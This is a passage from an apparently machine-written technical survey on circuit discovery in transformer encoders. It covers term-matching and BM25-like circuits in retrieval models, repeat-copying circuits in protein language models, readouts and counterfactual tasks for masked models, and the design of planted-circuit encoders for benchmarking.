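For the query "average snowfall nyc", they took a document about New York's weather and added "snowfall" to the end of one copy and the filler word "a" to the end of the other. In a second set of pairs, they replaced every occurrence of a query term with filler. They then ran the model on the lower-scoring document and patched in activations from the higher-scoring one. An effect of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference in score, and 0 means it did not change the score. Using the relevance score for a fixed query as the readout thus avoids the problem with using a plain distance between embeddings.

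Chen and colleagues found a group of heads in the earlier layers that detect duplicate tokens and pass the information to later heads. TAS-B encodes a document without access to the query and compares their vectors afterwards, so these heads can detect only that a word recurs within the document.

The pairs came from the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most when the documents were edited. Choosing these queries makes the effects easier to measure, but the same heads may matter less for ordinary queries.

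Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, repeated the key experiments behind this result and confirmed that the model's encoding captures information about query terms. They also applied the method to Spanish and Chinese data. Another follow-up, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025), reports a group of heads for another retrieval rule.

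These experiments establish where information about term frequency is located. Patching one activation at a time doesn't show which head feeds which, or whether the heads it identifies could perform the task with everything else ablated.

### A BM25-like computation in a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder processes the query and the document together, which is slow, so search systems mostly use it to re-rank a shortlist. The input order is CLS, query, separator, document, separator. The relevance score comes from the vector at CLS, the first position, so all the information used for the score has to move from right to left to reach it.

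Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a 12-layer cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a compact model of the BERT type. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents, and much older than neural retrieval:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / [ f + k · (1 − b + b · L) ], summed over the query terms t.

Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight. The constant k controls how quickly further occurrences stop adding to the score, and b controls the penalty for long documents. With k = 0.5 and a document of average length, the factor that multiplies IDF is 1 for one occurrence, 1.2 for two and 1.29 for three.

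Lu and colleagues used path patching, as Wang and colleagues had for IOI. One version of a document might read "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and the other would end with an extra "Quebec" or with the related word "Toronto". Working back from the score, they found 19 heads in three groups:

- **Matching heads** (13 heads, in layers 0 to 8). Tokens attend strongly to other copies of themselves and weakly to words of similar meaning. The total attention from a query word to the document therefore works as a soft count of matches.
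- **Contextual query heads** (8.10 and 9.11). All query tokens attend to the one or two rarest words in the query, which spreads the counts for those words across the whole query.
- **Scoring heads** (10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10). CLS attends to the query tokens and collects their counts. Head 10.1 concentrates on rare words (its attention has a correlation of 0.88 with IDF), while 10.10 mostly covers common ones.

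The rest of the BM25 formula also has counterparts in the model. In most matching heads, attention to a query word rises sharply at its first occurrence in the document and only slightly at later ones. IDF appears to be stored in the token embeddings, whose strongest single direction has a correlation of −0.71 with it. When Lu and colleagues edited a word's value along this direction, the scores of documents containing the word mostly changed as BM25 would predict.

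Mean-ablating the 13 matching heads cut the average score of documents with an extra query term from 5.1 to −4.4. The model clearly depends on these heads, but a large drop doesn't show that they are specific to term matching, as Li and Subramani's results for decoders illustrate.

To test the mechanism as a whole, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the cross-encoder's score from the matching heads' attention and the IDF values in the embeddings. Across 12 datasets, with a separate regression for each query length, the median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores was 0.84 (about 70% of the variance), compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

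They also compared rankings using NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top. The regression averaged 0.45, or 88% of the cross-encoder's 0.51. But regressions on random features reached 0.35, and ordinary BM25, which had supplied the shortlists, reached 0.53. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a system ranks documents the way the cross-encoder does.

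The regression also tests something different from ablating the rest of the model. It shows that the matching heads and embeddings hold enough information to predict most of the score, but not that the 19 heads can compute the score by themselves. The six contextual and scoring heads aren't part of the regression. Lu and colleagues left the MLPs for later work, so this circuit, like the one for IOI, doesn't include them.

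Path patching gives some information about edges, but Lu and colleagues report it group by group. If every head fed every head in later groups that it could reach, and the scoring heads fed the output, the circuit would have 87 edges. To build a reference circuit for edges, we would need to know which of the 87 are real.

### A second look at the same model

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, examined the same MiniLM model along with MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, cross-encoders built on the two original sizes of BERT. They thought path patching would take too much compute for three models and ten datasets, so they used neuron integrated gradients. This method gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the real text and attributes to each component its share of the change in the output.

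Eight of the ten MiniLM heads with the highest attribution are among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found. Ten heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include about one of those 13. Two groups using different methods therefore found much the same heads in a trained encoder, which is good evidence that those heads matter.

None of the contextual or scoring heads made the top ten, but an experiment by Vast and colleagues indirectly supports the location of the scoring heads. They blocked all attention from other tokens to CLS, starting at the first layer and extending the block one layer at a time. Rankings held up until the block reached the last few layers, so the information used for ranking must reach CLS late, as expected if the scoring heads are in layer 10.

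The two groups disagree more about what the heads do. Lu and colleagues found that patching had almost identical effects for exact and related words, and concluded that the model treats both kinds of match similarly. Vast and colleagues associated heads 4.9 and 7.9, both on the shared list, with exact matches. They suggested that later heads such as 9.2, which is not in the earlier circuit, handle matches in meaning.

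Vast and colleagues also suspect that MiniLM's predictions depend on evidence that a document is irrelevant, rather than evidence that it is relevant. In one experiment they removed all attention except that of CLS to itself, then raised this remaining weight from 0 to 1. The predicted relevance of an unrelated document rose too, as if documents were scored as relevant unless other tokens lowered the score. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used a single query and document and put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. In a related ablation, meant to let CLS receive information only from itself, MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking performance. They take this as a sign that the ablation doesn't fully block information from other tokens.

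But they also found heads, including 9.10 and 10.11, that attend more strongly from the query to the document when the document is irrelevant. Neither of these two is in Lu and colleagues' circuit. If these heads affect the score, that circuit is incomplete. The list of matching heads is much better supported than any description of their function, and a reference circuit shouldn't depend on a researcher's interpretation of an attention pattern.

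Vast and colleagues came closer to ablating the rest of the model by learning a mask on attention. They divided the input into CLS, query, document and the two separators, and trained the mask to block as many attention routes between these parts as possible without changing the predictions. With the mask applied, MiniLM's NDCG@10 on one standard test set fell from 0.74 to 0.71, and no model had a statistically significant drop on any of the ten datasets. The mask shows which parts of the input must exchange information, but it leaves the MLPs untouched and doesn't identify connections between heads.

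The mechanism also varies between cross-encoders. All three models have matching heads, but MiniLM seems to refine the evidence in the query tokens before moving it to CLS, whereas MonoBERT-large moves rawer signals to CLS and refines them there. MonoBERT-base does some of both. A reference circuit for MiniLM would therefore apply only to that model, not to BERT-based cross-encoders in general.

### Repeats in protein sequences

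Protein language models learn from chains of amino acids much as BERT learns from text. Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies how two encoders, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy to recover an amino acid masked in the other. The intact copy can be on either side of the mask.

Pomerants and colleagues used three versions of the task: random sequences with an artificial repeat, natural proteins with two identical copies, and natural proteins whose copies differ by some substitutions. ESM-3 gave the right answer 99.8%, 99.0% and 79.0% of the time, respectively, and they analysed only the cases it got right.

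For the counterfactual inputs, they replaced each amino acid in the unmasked copy with its closest evolutionary substitute. In one example, the unmasked copy has a V (valine) at the position that matches the mask, and the counterfactual has an I (isoleucine) there. They measured the log probability of the correct amino acid. They ranked attention heads and MLPs with a node-level form of EAP-IG, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with those from the counterfactual input.

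ESM-3 needed about 14% of its components to exceed 85% faithfulness on artificial and identical repeats, and about 17% on approximate ones. The circuit for approximate repeats also worked on the other two types, with faithfulness above 100%, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully recover performance on approximate ones. The model seems to use one core mechanism, plus extra components for approximate repeats.

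In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 heads turned up consistently when the researchers repeated the search for the approximate-repeat circuit. They sorted these heads by behaviour:

- 99 attend to positions at a fixed distance before or after the current one.
- 43 favour particular amino acids.
- The other seven are induction heads, which attend from a position in one copy to the matching position in the other.

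The circuit also includes most of the MLP blocks, but about 3% of the neurons in each block are enough to preserve most of the circuit's performance. ESM-C has a similar mechanism but lacks some neurons that ESM-3 uses to track the protein's local folding.

Pomerants and colleagues ran the circuit with everything else ablated, which makes theirs the most complete circuit analysis of a trained encoder discussed here. However, their choice of counterfactual probably narrows what the circuit covers. Because the substitutes are biochemically similar to the originals, the altered copy is still an approximate repeat. Components that only detect approximate repeats may have nearly the same activations on both inputs, in which case the method would leave them out.

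### A sorting model small enough to read in full

A much smaller encoder can be explained more fully. At a training camp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP to sort lists of up to ten digits. The bidirectional model has about 15,000 parameters. It sorted every list correctly in the initial tests and failed on two of a million further lists. A causal model that had to write out the sorted list one digit at a time did worse, sorting 96.8% of lists correctly on a hard test set.

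The bidirectional model doesn't need to find the smallest digit, then the next smallest, and so on. Each position computes its own answer directly. For a list a₀, a₁, …, the digit in place k of the sorted list, counting from 0, is the x that maximises

f_k(x) = Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5) · x.

Take the list 5, 2, 5. The sum is flat up to x = 2, falls by 1 per step between 2 and 5, and falls by 3 per step after that. For k = 0, the second term adds 0.5 per step, so the total rises until 2 and then falls, and the answer is 2. For k = 1 it adds 1.5, and for k = 2 it adds 2.5. In both cases the total rises until 5 and then falls, so the answer is 5. The answers match the sorted list 2, 5, 5, so the method also handles duplicates.

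Qi and Zhong found each part of this formula in the weights. Attending to a digit adds a roughly piecewise linear curve to the logits that peaks at that digit. Most positions attend almost equally to the digits 0 to 8, which produces the sum. Attention to the start token increases steadily with position and supplies the (k + 0.5) · x term. The exceptions are the digit 9, which gets less attention than the others, and the first position, which simply favours small digits.

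We know more about how this model works than about any of the larger encoders, but it's almost useless for scoring circuit discovery. It has a single head, so its graph has only three nodes (the input, the head and the output), and a method that returned the entire model would be right. All the interesting structure is inside the head, and methods that search for heads and edges don't analyze that structure.

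### Encoder support without an encoder test

Some discovery methods explicitly support encoders. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one that splits each activation into a part from a chosen component and a remainder, then carries both parts through the later layers by fixed rules. This estimates the component's contribution without patching. The rules include a causal mask only if the model has one, so the method can run on BERT. But Hsu and colleagues evaluated it on IOI, greater-than and docstring, so its average AUROC of 97% against hand-found circuits does not measure its accuracy on encoders.

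Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, come a little closer. They trained a transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers on ten string operations, such as reversing a sequence or swapping its first and last symbols. To find circuits, they learned masks over individual neurons. The circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 on their measure of faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model's output. However, only half of the model is an encoder, and nobody knows the correct circuit for any of the operations.

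To check their method, Mondorf and colleagues also compiled four of the operations with Tracr and recovered every neuron of the known circuits. Two of the four, reversing and swapping, require information from later tokens, but the models were still compiled rather than trained. None of this work provides a benchmark for trained encoders, and InterpBench's small bidirectional models remain the closest to one.

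### How the candidates measure up

| Circuit | Nodes | Edges | Run with the rest ablated | Checked by a second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency in TAS-B (Chen and colleagues) | a group of heads | broad direction only | single activations patched | yes |
| BM25 in MiniLM (Lu and colleagues) | 19 heads, no MLPs | between groups of heads | regression instead | matching heads only |
| Repeats in ESM-3 (Pomerants and colleagues) | heads and MLPs | circuit defined by nodes | yes, over 85% faithful | same team, second model |
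| Sorting (Qi and Zhong) | one head | trivial | nothing left to ablate | unknown |

No one knew independently which algorithm any of these models used. BM25 existed long before the cross-encoder, but it only gave Lu and colleagues a hypothesis to test.

The ESM-3 circuit looks best in the table, but using it to score discovery methods would be partly circular because Pomerants and colleagues found it with a version of EAP-IG. EAP-IG would therefore have an advantage over any method that ranks components differently. The advantage could be large, because the EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits overlapped little in the decoders Li and Subramani studied.

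The ESM-3 circuit is also a poor basis for scoring edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia decoders and extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing edge of the selected nodes than when they kept only the edges ACDC had chosen. We may therefore learn very little about which edges are needed from a set of nodes that passes a faithfulness test.

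Their repeated runs also produced circuits with different edges that performed the same function. If encoders are as redundant, one run of a discovery method can't identify the one correct circuit, however faithful its result. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, much as Pomerants and colleagues kept only the heads that appeared consistently.

The eight MiniLM heads that both groups found are less exposed to circularity, because path patching and gradient attribution both identified them. They could serve as a partial reference for term matching, since a method that ranks them near the bottom has probably failed. But researchers can't use them to count false positives, because some of the other 136 heads also contribute and the role of the MLPs is unknown. AUROC requires a label for every node or edge, and none of these trained encoders has a full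 set of labels.

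## Test tasks for trained encoders

Researchers who test circuit discovery on an ordinarily trained encoder don't have a full set of node and edge labels, so they have to rely on faithfulness, which requires a task, counterfactual inputs and a readout. Most existing tasks are designed for decoders.

### Do encoders need tasks of their own?

Encoders arguably don't need their own benchmark for circuit discovery. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG run on encoders without modification, and their main weaknesses, such as EAP's linear estimate, come from parts that encoders and decoders share. A method that works on GPT-2 should then work on BERT, and an encoder benchmark would mostly confirm the results of a decoder one. This argument has some practical support, since Pomerants and colleagues used a form of EAP-IG on protein encoders and found circuits that were more than 85% faithful.

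Even among decoders, success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, used slower activation patching because edge attribution patching didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits. An encoder also needs a different readout and different counterfactual inputs, and Mueller and colleagues argue that both define the task.

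The mechanism may differ as well. The most direct evidence is *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026), which compares two decoders, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with Dream and DiffuLLaMA, masked diffusion models that other researchers had made from them by further training. A masked diffusion model writes text by filling in mask tokens over several steps. It counts as an encoder here, even though it generates text, because every position can attend to every other.

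The researchers used two tasks that a model can solve from the preceding text alone, IOI and greater-than, and two that depend on the whole sequence, Countdown and infilling. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. In infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a text. The researchers ran EAP-IG on 500 examples that both models in a pair got right, kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model, and calculated the average layer of those edges, weighted by score. The numbers of shared edges below are calculated from the reported Jaccard overlaps.

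| Task | Decoder | Edges shared with its diffusion model | Average layer, decoder | Average layer, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen2.5 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA-2 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
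| Infilling | LLaMA-2 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On both whole-sequence tasks, the important edges moved to much earlier layers. The counts of shared edges show a less clear pattern. The Qwen pair shares more edges on infilling than on IOI, and the LLaMA pair shares only about a tenth of its edges on greater-than, although all the evidence for that task is in the left context. Kong and colleagues caution that the conversion changed the training objective and data as well as the attention, so they don't attribute the differences to any one of these.

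*ENTP* (2024) compares encoder and decoder attention under the same objective. It trains encoders to predict the next token by recomputing attention over the whole text so far at every step. One of its counting tasks, Count3, proved hard for decoders. Llama3-8B learned an easier task, Count2, from the same prompt format, so the paper attributes the difficulty to causal attention. At least some computations therefore suit one architecture better than the other.

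A different mechanism doesn't necessarily make a discovery method less accurate. Those who argue against new tasks are right that EAP-IG doesn't need to be redesigned for encoders, but they assume that its error rate is the same on encoders as on decoders, and none of these studies measured that. To find out, researchers would need to score the same method on an encoder and a decoder of the same size, trained on the same data, with a known circuit in each.

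### A readout for each kind of output

At a mask token, the readout can be the usual logit difference:

r(x) = z_a(x) − z_b(x),

where z_a is the logit of the right answer and z_b that of the answer to the counterfactual input. The formula assumes that each answer is a single token. BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, and a two-piece answer needs two mask tokens. These reveal the length of the answer, so the model can rule out every one-piece alternative without doing the task. The simplest solution is to use only words that are single tokens in every model under test.

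For longer answers, researchers can mask each token of the answer in turn and add up the log probabilities:

PLL(x) = Σ log P(w_t | all the other tokens), summed over the answer's tokens w_t.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) uses this pseudo-log-likelihood to score encoders on their understanding of phrases such as "not to mention". The score is awkward for circuit discovery because each term has its own input and therefore its own activations to patch. The visible pieces of a word can also reveal the masked piece. The paper follows Kauf and Ivanova (2023), who reduce this second problem by also masking the later pieces of the same word. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) extends attribution patching to answers of several tokens.

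For a classifier that reads the CLS vector, the readout is the difference between two class logits:

r(x) = c_y(x) − c_y′(x),

where y is the right class for the original input and y′ the right class for the counterfactual. The difficulty is that pretrained BERT has no such classes. Fine-tuning adds a classifier but ties the circuit to one fine-tuned model. Researchers could freeze the encoder and train only the classifier, but it might then pick up information that BERT itself never uses. Some tasks can avoid the classifier altogether. "The film was a delight. It was MASK." turns sentiment into a logit difference between *great* and *terrible*.

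For embeddings, let E(q) be the vector of a query, E(d) that of a document and E(d′) that of a counterfactual document. The readout is the change in cosine similarity:

r = cos(E(q), E(d)) − cos(E(q), E(d′)), where cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The similarity score depends on both the query and the document. If the same encoder processes both, ablating a component changes both vectors, and the score doesn't show which change mattered. Mean ablation can even make the raw similarity useless. Replacing every component with its average gives all texts the same vector, so the empty circuit scores any query and any document as a perfect match, with a similarity of 1.

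Researchers can avoid both problems by computing E(q) once with the full model and patching only the document's activations with those from d′. Suppose the similarity is 0.80 for the original document, 0.72 for the counterfactual, and 0.78 when only the circuit processes the original. The circuit recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 difference, so its faithfulness is 0.75. A second experiment, with the document fixed, would cover the query side.

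Small differences make this ratio unstable. If the two similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, a circuit that gives 0.83 has a faithfulness of 4. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found the same problem when they looked for circuits that explain a decoder's answer to a single question. On one question, the readout was −0.04 for the original, −0.16 for the counterfactual and 0.10 for the circuit, and the usual formula gave 2.15. They propose a bounded score, normalised deviation faithfulness:

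NDF(C) = 1 − min( |(m(N) − m(C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))|, 1 ),

where m(N), m(C) and m(∅) are the readouts of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model. The circuits in both examples get 0, because each misses the full model's readout by more than the whole difference between the two inputs. The bound stops a few extreme values from dominating an average. It doesn't make a pair informative if the encoder barely distinguishes the two inputs, so a benchmark should also set a minimum difference.

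### Five possible tasks

The examples below are illustrations, not items from an existing benchmark. The copying task follows the protein experiments by Pomerants and colleagues, and the retrieval task follows Chen and colleagues' work on term frequency.

| Task | Example | Counterfactual | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked IOI | "MASK gave the book to Mary after Mary and John arrived" (John) | "to John" instead of "to Mary" (Mary) | "to Ann" (no reason to prefer either name) |
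| Agreement with a later cue | "The MASK near the window are broken" (keys) | "is broken" (key) | "may be broken" (either) |
| Copying a repeat | "k r MASK t b … k r m t b" (m) | "k r p t b" as the second copy (p) | random letters as the second copy |
| Query-term matching | query "owl diet", document "The barn owl hunts voles" | "The barn cat hunts voles" | the same two documents with the query "tax deadline" |
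| Entailment | "Every baker eats bread", then "Every tall baker eats bread" (entailed) | "One baker eats bread" as the first sentence (not entailed) | *cake* for *bread* in both sentences (still entailed) |

In masked IOI, everything that identifies the giver comes after the mask. The answer is now the subject of the sentence instead of the indirect object, but the model can still find it by ruling out the repeated name. The counterfactual keeps the mask in the same place and changes only visible words. Kong and colleagues followed the same rule for their diffusion models.

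This counterfactual changes both who receives the book and which name is repeated. To separate the two, a researcher could test the circuit on "MASK gave the book to her after Mary and John arrived". The answer is still John, but no name occurs twice, so a circuit that only detects repetition should fail.

The encoder may also predict *He* or *She* at the mask. The logits of *John* and *Mary* could then differ greatly even though both names have almost no probability, so a benchmark should report that probability as well. Some tokenizers, including GPT-2's, also use different tokens for a word at the very start of a text and the same word after a space. With such a tokenizer, the *John* that fills the mask would be a different token from the *John* that occurs later, and the circuit would have to convert one into the other.

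To compare encoders directly with decoders, one can reword the sentence as "After Mary and John arrived, the book was given to Mary by MASK". All the evidence now comes before the mask, so a decoder can complete the same sentence without the mask token.

*A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models* (2020) used a task similar to agreement with a later cue. It masked the noun before *who*, *which* or *that* in real sentences, such as "so many of the MASK that we treat are obscure", where the missing word is *diseases*. BERT did best of the models tested, but all of them had trouble with *which*. In one sentence, the missing word was *man* and the model predicted a comma. Putting an article directly before the mask would make such a prediction much less likely. *Who* and *which* could also serve as a pair of inputs, with the logit of *man* minus the logit of *vase* as the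 readout.

The copying task shows that induction heads can work differently in an encoder. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token A, attends to the token B that followed it, and makes B more likely to come next. A masked position has no current token to match, so the model has to match the neighbouring tokens instead. In ESM-3, the fixed-distance heads act first, and the induction heads in the middle layers then attend to the position in the other copy that lines up with the mask.

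Researchers who look for an encoder's copying heads with a test designed for decoders could miss them. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores decoder heads on two attention patterns. In the first, which it uses to detect induction, a token attends to the token that followed its earlier copy. In the second, which it calls anti-induction, a token attends to the earlier copy itself. An encoder's copying heads match the second pattern.

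The choice of counterfactual determines how much of the copying circuit a method can find. Changing only the *m* in the second copy leaves the repeat recognisable, so the method will probably miss the components that detect the repeat, as in the protein study. Replacing the whole second copy with random letters removes the repeat, so the method can find those components too. A benchmark could use both counterfactuals and check that the circuit found with random letters contains most of the one found by changing only the *m*.

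A task is useful only if the encoder solves it using the intended cue. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT could predict a verb from who acts on whom. BERT-base's top prediction was correct in 14.8% of sentences. When generic words replaced the subject or the object, accuracy fell only to 12.5%, so the model made little use of the full relation between the two nouns. Masked IOI also depends on who acts on whom, and BERT-base may well fail it.

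Newer encoders can do much better, but larger models don't always score higher. On the semantic tests in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, BERT-base scored between 44 and 50, a recent encoder with 400 million parameters scored between 91 and 95, and a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family scored between 56 and 94. Researchers therefore need to check that each model can do the task before looking for a circuit.

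Another safeguard is to hold back some of the vocabulary. MIB's private IOI test set contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so a circuit can't score well merely because it works for the names used to find it.

### Texts of different lengths

If each head or MLP is a single node, its effects at all positions are added together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* shows that an edge can then score near zero if it raises the readout at one position and lowers it at another, while an edge with slight effects everywhere can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, letting opposite effects cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of sentences changed.

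The paper's solution is to give every component a separate node at each position. This is straightforward if all the sentences line up token by token. Otherwise, position 2 might hold *war* in one sentence and the first half of "Black Plague" in another. The method handles this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example:

1. Divide each example into the spans, such as the event, the starting year and the words between them.
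2. Score every edge between individual tokens.
3. Add up the scores of all edges that run from one span to another, and average the totals over the examples. This produces a smaller graph with one position per span.
4. Build the circuit backwards from the logits at the last position, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into it.
5. To measure faithfulness, turn each edge between spans back into all the token-level edges it stands for.

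A language model can write and apply the schema. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input also identified the tokens that most affected the target model's output, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

For an encoder, the search would have to start from the mask token or CLS, or, for a pooled embedding, from every position that enters the average. The graph would also need edges from later positions to earlier ones, but these add little on short texts. For a 12-token sentence in a model the size of GPT-2 small, the graph has about 424,000 edges with a causal mask, most of which connect components at the same position. Removing the causal mask adds about 28,500 edges, or 7%. At 512 tokens, the increase is 77%.

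The rule about the order of spans may be less strict for encoders. In a decoder, information can flow from the first name to the second but not back, so the researchers had to split IOI into two datasets, one for each order of the names. An encoder has links in both directions, so one graph could cover both orders. But the model may still treat the two orders differently, for example by using heads that always attend one position to the left, and averaging over the orders could then mix two mechanisms.

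Attention to later tokens also removes a safeguard against false positives. In a decoder, every activation before the first changed token is identical on the original and counterfactual inputs. In "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the counterfactual changes only the eighth token, *41*, so all edges that start at the first seven positions have a score of exactly zero. In an encoder, the change can reach every position after one round of attention. Many more edges then get small non-zero scores, which gives a method more chances to include edges that don't matter. Error rates measured on decoders may therefore not carry over to encoders, and researchers could test this on a matched encoder and decoder.

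### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

The Ettin suite, introduced in *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), contains an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same number of layers and heads, and both were trained on the same open data, up to 2 trillion tokens. Comparing BERT with GPT-2 would show little about attention direction, because they differ in training data and much else, but the Ettin pairs remove most of those differences. The release also includes 236 checkpoints per model and the order of the training data.

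Two differences remain: the direction of attention and the training objective. If a discovery method did worse on the encoder, either could be responsible.

The suite also includes models that Weller and colleagues trained for another 50 billion tokens with the opposite objective. Attention and objective change together in these models, so they don't separate the two factors either, but they help show how much of a model's original training persists. The original training seems to matter a good deal, since an ordinary encoder with 400 million parameters beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder converted this way on MNLI, a standard test of natural language inference. The converted decoders also predict a masked token from the position before it, so a readout taken at the mask would be at the wrong position.

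To isolate the effect of attention direction, researchers need to compare models trained on the same objective. The encoders in *ENTP* meet this condition, but they receive no tokens to the right of the one they predict. The complementary experiment would be to train a causal model to restore masked tokens and compare it with an Ettin encoder of the same size.

Even without that model, researchers could test EAP on the smallest Ettin pair. Each model has seven layers of four heads, which gives only 1,520 edges, counted as in GPT-2 small. Researchers could patch every edge and compare the true effects with EAP's estimates, separately for the encoder and the decoder. Syed and colleagues did this for a small decoder and found a fairly weak correlation between the two. The test needs no reference circuit and would show directly whether EAP's linear estimate is worse in an encoder. If models this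 small can't do the task, researchers could use the 150-million-parameter pair. Each of those models has about 112,000 edges, so patching them all would be slower but still feasible.

Comparing an encoder with a decoder would require sentences with all the evidence to the left of the masked token, such as the reversed form of masked IOI. A decoder can't do the other form, or any task that depends on later tokens, so it can't provide a baseline for them.

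## Planted-circuit encoders and how to score methods on them

Tasks such as masked IOI let researchers run a discovery method on BERT, but they don't supply a correct circuit to compare the result with. Researchers must plant a circuit in an encoder to have one. The existing planted encoders have toy inputs and outputs, so a benchmark for models like BERT needs new planted encoders.

### What a planted encoder needs

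| Requirement | By compiling | By training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circuit that fails without later tokens | yes, Tracr's default | yes | many simple programs never use later tokens |
| Output at a mask token | one definite word, no probabilities | yes | the program doesn't specify how probable the wrong words should be |
| Output at CLS | yes, with an ordinary token as CLS | yes | Tracr programs can't access the built-in start token |
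| Pooled embedding | single numbers only | probably | someone must define the correct embedding |
| Layer normalisation | not in Tracr | yes | outside nodes can change the scale of the stream |
| Padding and separator tokens | yes, as extra vocabulary | yes | the program must ignore them |
| Several tasks in one model | side by side, sharing no variables | yes, with shared MLPs | swaps between tasks can produce meaningless inputs |

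Special tokens are awkward to handle in Tracr because an attention head can't combine conditions on two separate variables. Suppose a head must find the name that occurs only once in a sentence. CLS, SEP (the separator) and a lone padding token also occur only once, so the head must check both that a position holds a name and that its token isn't repeated. Lindner and colleagues' workaround is to merge the two variables first, but this takes an extra MLP and a dimension for every pair of values.

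Layer normalisation lets nodes outside the circuit affect it indirectly. It rescales the residual stream by the stream's size before each component reads it, so an outside node that writes a large vector weakens every signal in the circuit, even if no later component reads that vector. Strict IIT penalises this only if the vector's size varies between inputs.

If an encoder produces a pooled embedding, researchers could train it to give two texts a high similarity when they mention the same person. But the embedding averages over all positions, so a node outside the planted circuit could raise the similarity at one position and lower it at another. These effects would cancel, so a penalty on the final output would not detect either.

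Anders and Garriga-Alonso have already planted several circuits in one model. Each input starts with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head reads it. Swapping only that token could make the program check brackets in a string of letters, so they also replaced any tokens outside the new task's vocabulary with random ones from it. An encoder whose tasks all use the same words wouldn't have this problem.

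Their circuits share MLPs but not heads, and they ran out of time to test whether individual neurons serve several tasks. Circuits in ordinary models also share heads. Li and Subramani cite a study in which GPT-2 Medium reused 78% of the heads in its IOI circuit for a task about coloured objects.

### A worked example: masked IOI

The following design is an illustration, not an existing model. It uses two sentence templates:

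- "MASK gave the book to Mary after Mary and John arrived"
- "It was MASK when Mary and John met who thanked Mary"

The answer to both is John, and all the evidence comes after the mask. Together, the templates put the unrepeated name in each of the three name slots, so the model can't learn to ignore any of them. With 50 names and an optional *yesterday* at the end, the templates produce 19,600 sentences, each padded to 16 tokens. A fifth of the name pairs are held out of training to check that the model hasn't memorised the answers.

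The model is a bidirectional transformer with two layers, each with four heads and one MLP, so it has the same 54 edges as the small model used earlier to explain AUROC. It normalises the stream before each component and gives a probability for every word at the mask. The program has three steps:

| Step | Value for *Mary, Mary, John* | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 2, 2, 1 | a head in layer 1 (the counting head) |
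| Mark tokens with a count above 1 | yes, yes, no | the MLP in layer 1 |
| At the mask, copy the unmarked name | John | a head in layer 2 (the copying head) |

Researchers would choose the two heads at random within their layers. The other six heads and the second MLP are outside the circuit. Five edges are true:

1. input → counting head, which compares the tokens
2. counting head → first MLP, which converts counts into marks
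3. first MLP → copying head, which avoids marked names
4. input → copying head, which needs the names themselves
5. copying head → output

The training loss combines the three parts of Strict IIT:

L = 0.4 · L_behaviour + 1.0 · L_IIT + 0.4 · L_strict

L_behaviour = −log P(right name), with no swap

L_IIT = −log P(program's answer after the swap), with one circuit node swapped

L_strict = −log P(right name), with a random set of outside nodes swapped

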